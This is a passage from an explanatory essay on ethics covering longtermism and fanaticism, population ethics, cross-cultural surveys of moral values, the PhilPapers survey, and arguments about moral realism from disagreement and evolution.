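Greaves and MacAskill think fanaticism is one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. Their main reply is that the probabilities in their argument aren't that small. People sensibly wear a helmet to cycle 35 miles, which carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and they estimate that $1 billion would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000. A $10,000 donation would lower it by only one in 10 billion, and they concede that such a chance may be too small to act on. But 100,000 people who each gave that much would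 contribute $1 billion. If their joint gift is reasonable, it would be odd for every contribution to it to be foolish. The reply is therefore fairly strong, as long as the estimate for the $1 billion is about right.

### Not knowing which way an act will push

Few people know much about the long-run effects of what they do. If Ana goes shopping today instead of tomorrow, she delays a few strangers by seconds, which changes when some of them conceive children and therefore who will be alive in a thousand years. Greaves and MacAskill think such effects cancel out in expectation, because Ana has no more reason to expect good effects from shopping today than from shopping tomorrow. Nearer and more predictable effects can then determine which choice is better. So the claim that these nearer effects are "rarely decisive" is false of most everyday choices, even if the future is vast.

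Deciding is harder when there are reasons on both sides. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future. They might have paid to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and never thought of promoting science. Someone who funds AI safety today might make catastrophe less likely, or might reassure companies enough that they build dangerous systems sooner. Greaves and MacAskill think it too pessimistic to say that such work is as likely to do harm as good. They also suggest that people who can't find a good way to help the far future could pay for research, or invest their money until a better opportunity appears.

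Large numbers magnify this sort of ignorance. Suppose that, with 10²⁴ lives at stake, Ana can't tell whether her donation would raise the chance of survival by one in a trillion or lower it by as much. The expected effect then ranges from a trillion lives gained to a trillion lost, and the few people she could save with mosquito nets make no noticeable difference to that range. If no estimate within it is more reasonable than the others, she is in the position of the council that had several scales and no correct one, and she has no best option. In that case, neither benefits to living people nor benefits to future people decide what she ought to do.

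Greaves and MacAskill reply that their argument fails only on unreasonable estimates. They say AI safety would do less good than mosquito nets if, for example, there will be only 10¹⁴ future people, the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.001 per cent, and $1 billion would reduce this risk by only 0.001 per cent of its size. Together, these numbers look too low. But anyone who accepts them still assumes that the money helps at least a little, and Ana doesn't know whether it does.

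### Scales that don't add

Someone who defends scoring every outcome with a single number could try to avoid favoring long shots by no longer summing the value of lives. One way is to use a bounded scale, on which no score can exceed a fixed maximum. For example, an outcome with n good lives might score n/(n + 10¹³), which is always less than 1. If the only other people are the 100 billion born so far, saving 1,000 lives adds about 10⁻¹⁰ to the score. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion lives adds at most 10⁻¹² to the expected score, so the safe option is about a hundred times as good.

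But each extra life adds less value as the number of lives grows. Suppose astronomers learned that 10¹⁷ happy aliens had lived and died in distant galaxies. Saving the 1,000 people would then add only about 10⁻¹⁸, while the long shot would add about 9 × 10⁻¹⁷, making it about ninety times as good. It is hard to believe that whether to rescue 1,000 people depends on how many aliens there used to be. Beckstead and Thomas raise a general problem of this kind for theories that avoid fanaticism.

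Tarsney and Thomas imagine 10 billion people with a welfare of 1 each. We could either raise them all to 2 or add any number of new people at 1.5. Adding enough people would produce the higher total welfare, but the average would stay below 1.5 no matter how many we added, whereas raising everyone would bring it to 2. So average utilitarianism seems to block the step from a vast future to "rarely decisive".

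Tarsney and Thomas show that the verdict changes if a large background population exists whatever we do. Let N be its size and c its average welfare. Adding n people at welfare w raises the average by n(w − c)/(N + n). When N is much larger than n, this is almost exactly n(w − c)/N. Since N is the same whatever we choose, we can compare options by adding up how far each new person's welfare is above c. The average then gives the same rankings as the additive view that subtracts c from everyone's welfare.

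The one-in-a-billion gain in survival shows how much the background matters. Suppose saving a person now adds 1 unit of welfare and each of 10¹⁴ future people would be 1 unit above the background average.

| Background | Rise in the average from saving 1,000 people | Expected rise from the gain in survival |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ (all humans so far) | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10²⁰ (with animals) | 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻¹⁵ |

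With only humans in the background, saving the 1,000 people is ten times as good as the gain in survival, but with animals included, the gain in survival is a hundred times as good as saving them. That is the same ratio we got by adding up lives and comparing 100,000 with 1,000.

Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for "variable value" views, on which extra lives count for less as the population grows, and for several egalitarian views. The egalitarian views come to behave like versions of the priority view. One exception is a view that ranks individuals from worst off to best off and gives each a fixed fraction of the weight of the one before. As the background population grows, slightly better-off people lose almost all their weight compared with worse-off people. Tiny benefits to the worse off can then outweigh astronomical benefits to people just above them, so this view never comes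 to resemble a sum. Tarsney and Thomas call its results very strange.

These results remove much, but not all, of the protection that an average seemed to offer. They require a background population that is large compared with the populations we can affect, and 10²⁰ animals are few compared with 10³⁶ people. No future, however large, can then raise the average by more than w − c, so the value of securing it is limited. The argument also assumes that past animals belong in the average and count as whole individuals. Tarsney and Thomas defend both assumptions, but someone who prefers averages because she cares about how well people live may reasonably reject them.

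### Generations as scaffolding

Life before the singularity would have no final value on a theory that judges history only by how it ends. On such a theory, two histories that lead to the same happy civilisation are equally good, even if only one includes centuries of slavery. This is a mistake, like judging a life solely by its last day. The theory also implies that if the last people suffered, nothing good that happened before them would count. Even someone who thinks the happiness of later minds takes priority over every earlier pleasure can reject this theory, since she can still let earlier lives decide between histories that are otherwise equal.

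Kant came close to describing history in this way. In *Idea for a Universal History* (1784), he suggested that human abilities develop fully only in the species, over many generations. He found it strange that earlier generations seem to toil only for later ones, and that only the last will live in the building their ancestors worked on. But he thought this was unavoidable if individuals die and the species goes on.

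The Russian writer Alexander Herzen was angrier. In *From the Other Shore* (1850), written after the revolutions of 1848 had failed, he asked whether the living are to be caryatids, the carved figures that hold up a building, supporting a floor for others to dance on some day. He thought that an infinitely distant goal was a trap rather than a goal, and that a worker should at least have his wages or some pleasure in the work.

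Someone who ranks outcomes by total welfare can tell Herzen that she counts the welfare of his caryatids, the people who hold up the floor, exactly as much as that of the people who will later dance on it. That answers the charge that she gives earlier lives no final value. But it won't satisfy him, because she will still ask people to sacrifice their own welfare whenever enough others will benefit.

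Suppose every unit of welfare that one generation gives up provides two units for the next. The first generation has 10 units to enjoy or pass on. If it passes on everything, the second will have 20, and if the second does the same, the third will have 40. With only three generations, the total is highest when the first two enjoy nothing. If there is no last generation, every generation can increase the total by waiting, and if all of them wait, nobody ever enjoys anything. The utilitarian is then caught in Herzen's trap, because there is no best plan and always preferring a better one can lose everything.

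In practice people can't work without enjoying something, and the returns to saving eventually fall. The risk of extinction also limits how long it is worth waiting. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the next generation will never exist, passing on a unit raises the expected total only if it gives that generation, should it exist, more than 1.25 units. So Thorstad's pessimist has less reason to demand sacrifices from people alive now. But a smaller risk or a higher return restores the demand, and maximising the total sets no limit on how much one generation may have to give up.

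Rawls discussed both Kant and Herzen in *A Theory of Justice* when he asked how much each generation should save. He thought their feelings were natural but misplaced. Benefits can pass only forwards in time, and since nobody can change this, justice applies only to how people deal with it. He objected that utilitarianism might demand heavy sacrifices from poorer generations for later ones that will be much better off. He proposed that each generation save what it could fairly want earlier generations to have saved, and that saving need continue only until just institutions are secure. He added that no generation exists to serve the aims of another.

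Rawls's proposal lets people accept "tiny share" without concluding that they owe almost everything to the future. Greaves and MacAskill argue that even people who reject "outcomes only" should often do what is best for the far future, because the stakes are so high and the sacrifice is fairly small. Someone choosing between charities, for example, gives up nothing extra by choosing the one that helps future people. They also hold that serious moral constraints still apply, so the good long-term effects of the French Revolution wouldn't justify the guillotine.

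This argument is plausible for small sacrifices. In wartime, most people accept that they may have to give up luxuries, and sometimes much more. But when money goes to asteroid detection, the person who loses out may be a child who would otherwise have had a mosquito net, rather than the donor. Scanlon's reason for rescuing Jones from the transmitter room applies to her too, because no future person has a complaint as serious as hers if each stands to gain only a minute chance of existing. Greaves and MacAskill object that this reasoning would also excuse people from voting or cutting carbon emissions, where the expected benefit to any one person is also tiny. But they acknowledge in a note that none of their examples involves leaving many identified people to die.

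## How much do people differ in what they value?

Four councillors might vote against the town's reservoir for four different reasons. The first expects it to leak, so she disagrees with its supporters about the facts. The second doubts that learning, which the reservoir would bring Cleo, is good for its own sake, so he disagrees about what is good. The third agrees that learning is good but gives more weight to relief from pain than the supporters do. The fourth accepts the supporters' figure for each person's welfare but doesn't think anyone should add the figures up. A vote count would record the same answer from all four. Much research on people's values has the same limitation, and often shows how far people differ more clearly than what they differ about.

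### Which values people rank highest

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz has asked people in dozens of countries to rate several dozen values, such as honesty, wealth and respect for tradition, as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 for a value they oppose to 7 for one of supreme importance. He groups these into ten broad values. In 2001 he and Anat Bardi compared average ratings from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 countries with those of schoolteachers in 56 countries and students in 54. Benevolence (care for people one is close to), self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) consistently ranked highest, while power, tradition and stimulation ranked lowest. In 83 per cent of the samples, the ranking of the ten values correlated at least 0.8 with the overall ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match.

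Two countries can have the same average rating for a value even when people within each country disagree about it. If half the people in each country rate tradition at 7 and the other half rate it at 1, both countries average 4. In 2011, Ronald Fischer and Schwartz looked at individual answers, including those of about 42,000 students and teachers in 67 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries, and most of the variation was among people within the same country.

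These surveys give a rough picture of what people think is good, but they don't measure how people would trade one good for another. A rating of 6 for benevolence and 3 for pleasure doesn't mean that a unit of benevolence is worth two units of pleasure. Respondents are also rating what matters in their own lives, so a monk may rate pleasure very low and still think it important that other people aren't in pain.

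### Moral verdicts across cultures

Anthropologists' records suggest that some moral judgements are almost universal. In 2019 Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched the records of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. They found 962 judgements, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people could admire someone who stole openly because it showed he wasn't afraid of anybody.

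Curry and his colleagues looked for these seven kinds of behaviour, so the study can't show how much of each society's morality lies outside them. The study is also compatible with a great deal of disagreement about how much each kind matters. Two societies may both praise helping relatives and dividing things fairly, but one may expect an official to find his nephew a job while the other would dismiss him for it.

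The Moral Machine, a website that Edmond Awad and colleagues described in 2018, made people choose between considerations. Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and decided who should die. The possible victims differed in number, age, sex, fitness, social status and other characteristics. The researchers collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Overall, visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans rather than animals, more lives rather than fewer, and the young rather than the old. The strength of these preferences varied between countries. The preference for sparing the young, for example, was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries than in a group of mostly Latin American ones.

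The website's visitors chose to take part, and young, educated men were heavily over-represented. Visitors also had to pick a victim and couldn't say that the car should treat both sides equally. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in 2020 that when people had that option, most wanted the car to ignore age, sex and status. So some of the apparent differences in preference between cultures may reflect how people choose when they can't decline.

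The Moral Machine stipulates the facts and varies several features at once, so it can separate disagreement about how much each feature matters from disagreement about facts better than a survey of values can. But it can't show whether people think that value is a sum, because those who think it is will save five people rather than one, and so will many who think it isn't.

Another study by Awad and colleagues, from 2020, bears more directly on whether outcomes alone settle what to do. They asked 70,000 people in 42 countries about runaway trolleys. About 81 per cent approved of diverting a trolley away from five people and towards one. Only 51 per cent approved of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although this also kills one person and saves five. In every country, more people approved of diverting than of pushing. Some participants may have doubted that a man's body would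 stop a trolley, which would be a disagreement about the facts. But if participants accepted the story, the number of deaths can't explain the difference. They may still have agreed that one death is a better outcome than five, since the question was about what to do.

### Happiness, suffering and population size

Until recently, few psychologists had studied how people combine the welfare of different people. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) reported nine experiments in which 5,776 participants judged imaginary populations with different numbers of happy and unhappy people. The paper begins with the example of a world that has 1 billion happy people and 1.5 billion unhappy ones, and forty years later has 3 billion happy and 2 billion unhappy. Whether that world has improved can depend on how much weight one gives to suffering.

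If an unhappy life is as bad as a happy one is good, the balance rises from −0.5 billion to +1 billion, so the world has improved. Someone who counts only suffering thinks the world is worse, because it has half a billion more unhappy people. Someone who counts both will also think it is worse if they give each unhappy life more than four times the weight of a happy one. At exactly four times, the balance is −5 billion on both dates. All these people can accept the same facts and agree that happiness is good and suffering is bad.

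On average, participants thought a population needed more happy people than unhappy ones to be good on the whole. They also thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. This counts against the suggestion that most people see creating happy lives as neutral, which philosophers often treat as the intuitive view.

Participants favoured populations with higher total happiness and those with higher average happiness. These preferences can conflict. Suppose ten people have a welfare of −100 each, and someone with a welfare of −90 joins them. The average rises from −100 to about −99, but the total falls from −1,000 to −1,090. Participants judged such additions to be improvements, which surprised the researchers. Prompting participants to reflect strengthened their preference for the better total.

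Of the studies described here, these experiments come closest to testing whether people judge a population by adding up its happiness and suffering. Participants compare populations described in those terms, so disagreement about other goods matters less, and they judge which population is better rather than what anyone should do. But a participant who wants 70 per cent of a population to be happy may give suffering extra weight, or may imagine that the unhappy people suffer very intensely. He may also dislike the inequality between the two groups, in which case he isn't simply adding.

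The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of the study. Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, praised its tests and statistics but warned that framing effects are hard to avoid in such surveys. He also thought some results seemed contradictory. Participants gave suffering more weight when they judged a whole population, but showed no matching asymmetry when they judged the addition of new people. David Reinstein, who summarised the evaluations, called the work a strong start but said more research was needed before anyone could be reasonably confident about what people in general think.

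An earlier pilot study, described by Caviola and colleagues, had a more extreme result. Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman asked 14 people whether they would press a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and ten other people a minute of similarly intense pleasure. All of them refused, and all but one said that no number of people enjoying themselves would change their minds. They may believe that no amount of pleasure outweighs the pain, or they may only be unwilling to hurt a stranger to please others. The sample is also too small to say much about people in general.

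The economist Dean Spears asked people whether it was morally relevant to a couple's decision to have another child that the child's life would be full of happiness, or that it would be full of suffering. Nearly 75 per cent thought both were relevant, and only 15 per cent thought the suffering was relevant but the happiness wasn't. Spears didn't ask how much each should count, so many of those who thought both relevant may still have given suffering more weight. On the single-scale view, everyone should think a larger population with excellent lives is better than a smaller one with equally excellent lives, but in another of his studies only 46 per cent of participants thought so.

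### How bad is extinction?

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. As Schubert (2018) explained in a talk, Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars, because they would think of the individuals who die. Parfit himself thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only the second destroys humanity's future.

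Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The psychology of existential risk*, tested his hypothesis on 2,507 people, drawn from the British public, the American public and British students. They replaced the wars with catastrophes that kill 80 per cent of people or all of them. Suppose that 8 billion people are alive and that 100 trillion more will live if humanity survives. The smaller catastrophe kills 6.4 billion people. If its survivors would recover fully, the larger one kills 1.6 billion more and also prevents the 100 trillion future lives. Adding up lives therefore implies that the difference between 80 and 100 per cent is far greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80 per cent.

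Most people thought that humanity should prevent extinction, but they didn't think it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that leaves survivors who can recover. In one British group that read the plain version of the question, fewer than a quarter judged that going from 80 to 100 per cent of people dying made a greater difference than going from none to 80 per cent.

Schubert and colleagues report that people's answers changed considerably with the wording. More people found extinction uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species, when the catastrophe caused less direct harm, or when the researchers explicitly asked them to consider the long-term consequences. Most people agreed with Parfit when extinction would mean losing an extraordinarily good future.

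So people seemed to disagree about the value of the future partly because they were thinking about different things. A participant who expects the future to be short or miserable can agree with Parfit about value and still give the opposite answer. The plain question doesn't distinguish her from someone who thinks lives that never begin are no loss. The versions with a long or splendid future separate the two better, but they also direct people's attention to the consideration Parfit thought decisive. The samples also came from only two countries.

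### What philosophers accept

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the results of the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which included separate questions about several parts of the single-scale view. Of the 7,685 professional philosophers invited from around the world, 1,785 (23 per cent) completed the survey. The table gives the percentage who accepted or leaned towards each answer, leaving out those who skipped the question or didn't know enough about it.

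| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Are there moral facts? | Realism 62, anti-realism 26 |
| Which theory of right action? | Virtue ethics 37, deontology 32, consequentialism 31 |
| What is well-being? | Objective list 53, desire satisfaction 19, hedonism 13 |
| Would you enter the experience machine? | No 77, yes 13 |
| Which normative concept is most fundamental? | Value 37, reasons 25, ought 14, fit 7 |
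| Would you push the man off the footbridge? | Don't push 56, push 22 |

The wording here is simplified, since the footbridge question, for instance, was about what one ought to do. Deontologists hold that some acts are right or wrong for reasons other than their outcomes, while virtue ethicists start from good character. On an objective-list theory, things such as friendship and knowledge make a person's life go better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them.

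Respondents could endorse more than one answer. Only 21 per cent accepted consequentialism and neither of its rivals, and PhilPeople's *Survey Results* show that about a third of those who answered did not choose exactly one of the three theories.

The survey article doesn't report how many realists were also consequentialists, but with 1,067 realists and 532 consequentialists, the share of realists who were consequentialists was at most just under half. Counting only the 373 people who endorsed consequentialism alone, the limit is 35 per cent. If realists were as likely as everyone else to be consequentialists, the figure would be about 31 per cent. Judging by the totals by themselves, it could even be zero, because the 718 respondents who didn't endorse realism could include all the consequentialists.

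Another result gives some reason to doubt that realism and consequentialism go together. The survey included a question about Humean accounts of practical reason, on which what people have reason to do depends on what they want. Consequentialists were more likely than others to accept such accounts (correlation 0.49), and realists were less likely (−0.40). These correlations are still compatible with a wide range of figures for how many people are both realists and consequentialists.

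However many realists are also consequentialists, fewer will accept the whole single-scale view, because "consequentialism" also covers Moore's view and the priority view, neither of which treats value as a plain sum of welfare. The survey had no question about whether value is a sum, or at what rate one good makes up for another. Its results can separate disagreement about what is good for people from disagreement about whether outcomes alone determine what is right, but they can't show how many philosophers would add up welfare.

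The result on the experience machine is hard to interpret, because a philosopher might refuse to enter because she thinks pleasure isn't the only good, but also because her children need her or she doesn't trust the machine. The question about well-being better measures what philosophers think is good for people, and there too only 13 per cent favoured hedonism. But only about 970 people answered it, because it was one of 60 questions that most respondents could leave out.

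Fewer than a quarter of the philosophers invited completed the survey. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were over-represented by about half, and women were under-represented by about a quarter. Correcting for specialism and gender lowers the share of realists by about two percentage points and the share of consequentialists by about one. Bourget and Chalmers say there are probably other biases they couldn't measure. The questions and respondents came mainly from English-language analytic philosophy, and more than half of the respondents worked in the United States.

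The order of the questions mattered in at least one case. Among philosophers who wouldn't push the man off the footbridge, 84 per cent would divert the trolley if they had answered the ordinary trolley question first, but only 67 per cent if they had answered the footbridge question first. These percentages leave out people who gave some other answer. Bourget and Chalmers found hardly any other effects of this size, so the survey's other figures are probably less sensitive to order. Philosophers seldom changed their minds. Among those who answered in both 2009 and 2020, the share who chose realism went from 55 to 56 per cent, although the share who chose only consequentialism fell from 29 to 24 per cent.

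### Do ordinary people think morality is objective?

People can agree on every value and still disagree about whether those values are objective. In 2008 the psychologists Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley gave American students statements about facts, morality, social conventions and taste, and asked whether each was true, false or a matter of opinion. They also told the students that someone disagreed with them and asked whether one of the two must be mistaken. The students treated moral statements as almost as objective as factual ones, and as much more objective than statements of taste. But they were far more inclined to see an objective truth about robbing a bank to pay for a holiday than about abortion.

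The samples were small, and the answers may not be about objectivity. A student who says that neither side has to be mistaken about abortion might think there is no fact of the matter, or might only mean that the question is hard and both sides have good arguments. Another might say that one person must be mistaken because he has broken the rules of their society, which is not what moral realists mean by "mistaken".

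Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Wright tried to avoid such confusions with a new survey design and got a very different result. Most of their participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought that the truth of a moral claim depends both on their own moral beliefs and on the dominant beliefs in their culture. Pölzler and Wright call this pattern "anti-realist pluralism". The two standards can conflict, for example when someone condemns hunting in a society that approves of it, so some participants may not have had a settled view. The participants were also not a representative sample of any country's population.

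It is therefore unclear whether most people are moral realists. In the online discussion *I think there’s enormous variation in what people mean by “moral realism”*, a commenter who has studied the problem reports considerable evidence that members of the public vary in how they interpret questions about metaethics. The commenter is confident that philosophers also varied in how they interpreted the PhilPapers question, but doubts that they differed radically. If that is right, the finding that 62 per cent of philosophers lean towards realism is more trustworthy than any figure so far for the public.

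## Does disagreement count against a single true scale?

People can want very different things even if there is a single scale of value. The scale can combine many kinds of good, as a decathlon score combines results from ten events, and it can also reward variety. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argues that human value has many dimensions and that losing just one could make the future almost worthless. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks the dislike of repetition, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it forever.

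A single scale can account for what is wrong with that future. Suppose an hour of a new experience scores 1 and each repetition scores half as much as the one before. A thousand different hours then score 1,000, while the same hour lived a thousand times scores less than 2. A single scale can also account for fragility, where losing one component destroys all the value. If a life's value is its pleasure times its discovery times its friendship, a life with 5 of each scores 125, while a life with 10, 10 and 0 scores 0. Adding the three would instead put the second life ahead by 20 to 15.

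If these formulas measure how well each life goes, they are compatible with a sum of welfare, because one can still add up the welfare of each life. But suppose a billion people each live the same delightful life once. None of them is bored, so anyone who thinks this future lacks something must value something other than welfare.

Yudkowsky's essay conflicts with the hope that any sufficiently intelligent mind would come to care about what is truly valuable. He thinks that most possible minds would not share human values, and that a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible would go on making them. A realist can accept this if she thinks the machine could learn what is good without caring about it.

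The harder problem for a single scale is that people disagree about how much each good counts. In the earlier choice between a clinic that relieves pain and a reservoir that brings learning, Ana may think a unit of learning is worth as much as a unit of relief and prefer the reservoir, while Ben thinks learning is worth half as much and prefers the clinic. If one scale is correct, at least one of them is wrong about how much learning is worth compared with relief.

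Such disagreements may be hard to notice until people have great resources. Wei Dai, in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, describes an alien who has all the values of a typical human and one much stronger wish, to fill the universe with matter that feels pleasure. As long as he can't do this, he seems almost entirely human. Dai suggests that people may be a little like this, since a galaxy's resources would easily satisfy most of their desires and leave only a few unsatisfied. If goods add up at fixed rates, those few desires would determine almost everything. Two people who agree about clinics and reservoirs could therefore disagree greatly about what to do with a galaxy.

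### Mackie's argument

Disagreement by itself doesn't refute realism. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, gives the example of ancient Greeks who thought slavery permissible. People now think it is wrong, but it doesn't follow that there is no objective truth about slavery, because the Greeks may have been mistaken. Enoch also considers the charge that realists are arrogant towards other cultures. Arrogance may be a reason not to tell people they are wrong, but it isn't evidence that they are right or that there is no objective truth on the matter.

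Disagreement would be a much bigger problem if moral truths were self-evident in the strong sense that nobody could understand them without accepting them. The Greeks' belief would then be very hard to explain. Enoch thinks realists can reject this claim, though they then need another account of how people know moral truths.

J. L. Mackie made a more careful argument in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). He began with the variation in moral codes between societies, periods and groups within a society. He thought people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, rather than living that way because they saw that it was right. Philosophers usually read him as arguing from the best explanation of this variation.

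1. People disagree deeply and widely about morality.
2. The best explanation is that their moral opinions reflect their ways of life, and not an objective moral reality that some people perceive better than others.
3. So their moral opinions probably do reflect their ways of life and not an objective moral reality.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls this reading questionable, but it is the one most realists have tried to answer. The conclusion implies that people's opinions are no guide to objective moral truths, which would leave little reason to believe in such truths, though it doesn't strictly rule them out.

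Mackie knew that scientists disagree too. He thought they do so because they are speculating from inadequate evidence, and that this is not a plausible explanation of moral disagreement. In a version of the argument that Sneddon (2009) describes, scientists from very different cultures can typically agree on which explanations are good, and realism about science helps explain their success, but ethics has no comparable record of agreement.

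### Would better thinking remove the disagreement?

Realists can reply that agreement sometimes takes a very long time even in physics. Physicists have argued for a century about what quantum mechanics implies about the world, and few people conclude that there is no fact of the matter. So the important question is whether moral disagreement would persist if everyone were well informed and reasoned well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such disagreement "radical".

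Much moral disagreement is clearly not radical. Two people may disagree about the death penalty because only one of them believes it deters murder. Societies that differ over polygamy may be applying a shared principle to different circumstances. Self-interest also distorts moral thinking more than it distorts physics. A slave owner has a lot to lose by admitting slavery is wrong, and a rich person has a motive to reject arguments for giving most of her money away.

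Some cases are harder to explain in these ways. In the 1950s the philosopher Richard Brandt studied the Hopi people of Arizona and concluded that some of their basic moral attitudes differed from those of white Americans for reasons other than factual beliefs. John Doris and Alexandra Plakias later drew on research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who found that white Southerners were more likely than white Northerners to accept violence as a response to insults. Nisbett and Cohen traced this to settlers from herding societies, where a man with a reputation for retaliating was less likely to lose his cattle. Northerners and Southerners seem to agree about what an insult is and what a punch does, so their disagreement may well be radical.

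David Brink's work suggests the reply that people who have never tried to make their moral beliefs systematic have not finished thinking. Perhaps Southerners and Northerners would agree if they finished. Nobody has tested this, and philosophers don't agree on what good moral reflection involves, so it is too early to say how much disagreement is radical.

Moral philosophers have done more of this reflection than most people, and they still disagree. Derek Parfit thought it was too early to count their disagreement against a single true scale. In *Reasons and Persons* he argued that religion had held back moral reasoning for most of history and that few people had yet pursued it without religious assumptions, so it was reasonable to hope for agreement later. In *On What Matters* (2011) he tried to show that Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists had been "climbing the same mountain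 on different sides". He admitted that if people would still have deeply conflicting moral beliefs under ideal conditions, it would be hard to maintain that they can recognise moral truths.

However, the agreement Parfit hoped for would not provide a scale. He combined the three traditions into the principle that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that everyone could rationally will, that nobody could reasonably reject, and that would make things go best if everyone followed them. People could accept this principle and still disagree about which outcomes are best. Parfit also came to think that many comparisons of value are imprecise, so he didn't expect even ideal reasoners to agree on exact amounts.

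After examining many versions of the argument from disagreement, Enoch concludes that disagreement itself has "almost no weight" against realism. Some versions are invalid, and some assume that realism is false. Others are a real challenge, but he sees no reason to think that realists can't meet it. He thinks the most serious objections don't essentially depend on disagreement.

Enoch defends the claim that some moral truths are objective. He points out that this doesn't require every moral truth to be objective, so his claim is compatible with a few values that exist only within a particular culture. A defender of the single scale can't make this concession about the value of outcomes, because if the rate between learning and relief varied with culture, Ana and Ben could both be right.

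### Street's Darwinian dilemma

One serious objection of the kind Enoch describes comes from evolution. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street argues that natural selection greatly influenced what people value. Most people think they have reason to avoid pain, look after their children and return favours, and ancestors who thought so left more descendants. She argues that realists face a dilemma about how this influence relates to the objective truth about value.

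If the evolutionary forces that shaped people's values are unrelated to the truth about value, it would be a remarkable coincidence if those values were anywhere near the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. Careful reflection may not help, because people test each of their values against other values that evolution also shaped.

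Suppose instead that evolution led our moral beliefs toward moral truths, because ancestors who could detect those truths survived more often. Street thinks there is a better scientific explanation. Parents who felt that they ought to feed their children fed them, and the children survived. This explains why people now feel this, whether or not parents ought to feed their children. Street concludes that realism is false and that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things.

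Her argument would work even if everyone agreed, and it makes agreement weaker evidence for realism. If a hundred students copy from the same notes, their identical answers don't confirm one another. Humans similarly all inherited their basic motives from the same ancestors. Darwin wrote that if people had been raised as hive bees are, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

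Enoch has replied elsewhere by supposing that survival is at least somewhat good. If it is, evolution led people towards some true beliefs about value by favouring beliefs that helped them survive, and there is no remarkable coincidence. Critics object that he assumes a moral truth in order to defend moral knowledge. The reply is still reasonable, because people also can't defend the reliability of their eyesight without relying on some of their senses.

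But Enoch's reply supports only the claim that people's beliefs about value are roughly accurate. It might explain how people know that injury is bad, but not how they could know the rate at which pleasure makes up for pain. An animal that ignores a predator once may never breed again, while one that misses a meal can usually find another. Evolution may therefore have given animals a stronger aversion to injury than desire for food, and people may give pain extra weight for that reason. If so, their sense of the right rate reflects what helped their ancestors breed, and that rate isn't correct just because survival is good.

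De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply to evolutionary arguments by arguing that people know by reason that everyone's good matters equally. If they are right, that would protect impartiality, but it would leave open how much pleasure makes up for a given pain and how much learning is worth.

### Gloor's test

Lukas Gloor, who objected to the argument for hedonism from introspection, has proposed a test of whether realism is true in a form that would matter to people who want to do good. He starts from the realism of Peter Railton, who held that what is good for a person is what she would want if fully informed, and that morality concerns what is good for everyone from an impartial standpoint. Gloor thinks this leaves too many questions open. For example, "impartial" might mean counting only people who exist anyway, or also counting those who will exist only if someone creates them.

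He calls the theory that would settle such questions the "One Compelling Axiology". It would have to give a complete account of what is good for someone and of what it means to do good impartially. It would also have to determine which beings count and by how much, whether it is good to create happy people, and how to compare worlds with infinitely many people.

Gloor then imagines philosophically inclined people reflecting under ideal conditions. They have as much time as they need, the best libraries, history's great moral philosophers brought back to life, and a superintelligent machine that answers any clear question. They can also try out other people's moral intuitions, and someone breaks up cliques before a charismatic member gains too much influence. Gloor would accept this kind of realism if nearly everyone found the question clear enough to answer and they gave largely the same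 answers. He expects the test to fail, because several theories of welfare and impartiality are coherent and attract careful people, but contradict one another.

One objection is that a truth may be undiscoverable. There was presumably an exact number of hairs on Julius Caesar's head when he crossed the Rubicon, but reflection could not reveal it now. The correct rate between learning and relief may be undiscoverable too. Gloor, however, says he doesn't understand what it would mean for a moral claim to be true if everyone could be wrong about it even under ideal conditions.

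The example of Caesar's hair shows that some truths are out of reach, but it helps the realist less than it seems to. We know what it would have been to count the hairs, so we know what kind of fact is missing. Someone who believes in an undiscoverable exchange rate has to explain what determines it. A hedonist can point to the intensity of feelings, as Hewitt did, but the answer is less obvious if learning has value apart from how it feels.

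People could also agree even if realism were false. Gloor admits that his reasoners might converge because they happened to share subjective values, and Street's argument gives a reason they might. Gloor still thinks their agreement would matter to anyone who wants to help others. If people with very different starting points all reached the same answer, he would have little reason to trust his present opinion over theirs.

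Another objection is that Gloor's test is too strict. Suppose everyone agreed under ideal conditions that people should reduce needless suffering, but agreed on nothing more specific. By Gloor's own method, that agreement would seem to reveal an objective moral truth. It would be an important one, since it might require people to give up meat from factory farms. Gloor has conceded that his criteria may be too strict, but he thinks realism would be rather trivial if it amounted only to this.

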